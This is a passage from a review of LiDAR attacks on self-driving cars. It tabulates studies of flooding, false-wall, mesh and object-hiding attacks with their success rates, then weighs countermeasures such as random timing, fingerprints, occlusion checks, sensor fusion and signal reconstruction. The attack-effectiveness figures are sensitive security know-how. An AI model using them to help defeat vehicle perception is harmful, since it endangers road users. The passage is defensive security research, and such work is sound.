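| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | Flooding | Real sensor on a car at 60 km/h | At least 96% success beyond 20 m without fingerprints |
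| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | Flooding and false wall | Complete vehicle at up to 5 and 15 km/h | One crash and one false stop shown |
| Cheng and colleagues | Rooftop mesh | Edited scans; simulation; one real-sensor demonstration | 17–44% loss of precision on KITTI |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Carried objects | Simulation; real sensor on a stationary vehicle | 94.6% in simulation, 81.6–90.6% with the sensor |
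| You and colleagues | Selected slices | Edited scans | 96.55% of cars hidden |

### Countermeasures

Random timing is the most clearly successful defence. An attacker who can't predict the scan can't place false points precisely, and Sato and colleagues call the synchronisation this requires virtually impossible on sensors with random timing. The defence doesn't stop flooding, which works without predicting the scan.

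Fingerprints help against flooding, but how much they help depends on the sensor. In indoor tests on two models, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area, while the adapted version removed 96–100%. When the attackers widened the area from 20° to 60°, the adapted attack removed only 38% on one model but still 90% on the other. On a third model, ordinary flooding worked without adaptation. Manufacturers added both features to stop sensors from interfering with one another, not for security. Stronger fingerprints would need more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes.

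Software can also check whether a scan makes physical sense. A solid object blocks the beams behind it, so a car with points showing through it is suspicious. This occlusion check mainly addresses false objects, while hidden objects can be detected by looking for an empty "shadow" with nothing in front of it. You et al. built one of these checks from its published description and ran it on 7,481 normal KITTI scans. It raised false alarms in 61% of them, too many for a car to brake at every alarm, often because it mistook naturally sparse areas for shadows.

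They also tried dropping ten of the scan's 30 slices at random, which reduced their attack's success rate from 99.16% to 59.14%. This result is hard to interpret, because deleting data shouldn't bring back an object's missing points. The test may instead have cancelled the attack in the dropped slices, which a real defender could not do.

Flooding leaves a distinctive random pattern, so Sato and colleagues expect it to be easy to notice. The car could then slow down, although they didn't test this. Recovering the scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that the finished point cloud is almost pure noise, and proposes working instead from the full signal the sensor receives.

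Other sensors can provide an independent check on LiDAR. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) studied false LiDAR returns that cause a vehicle to miscalculate its position. They compared the position estimated from LiDAR with one calculated from motion sensors, and report that this detected the attacks accurately and reduced the position error. The method protects the position estimate, but it can't detect a pedestrian who is missing from the LiDAR data.

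A camera could help protect against LiDAR attacks, at least in principle. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, hiding an object from LiDAR leads to a collision only if the system relies mainly on LiDAR when it combines its sensors and the attack continues with little interruption while the vehicle is close to the object. Sato and colleagues consider current camera fusion far from sufficient because cameras also have weaknesses, but they did not measure its effect. Li and colleagues list a 99% success rate for Camdar-adv, a combined attack on both sensors, though its LiDAR part uses Tu and colleagues' method. To find out how much a camera helps, researchers would need to repeat the Autoware test on the same vehicle with camera fusion on and off.
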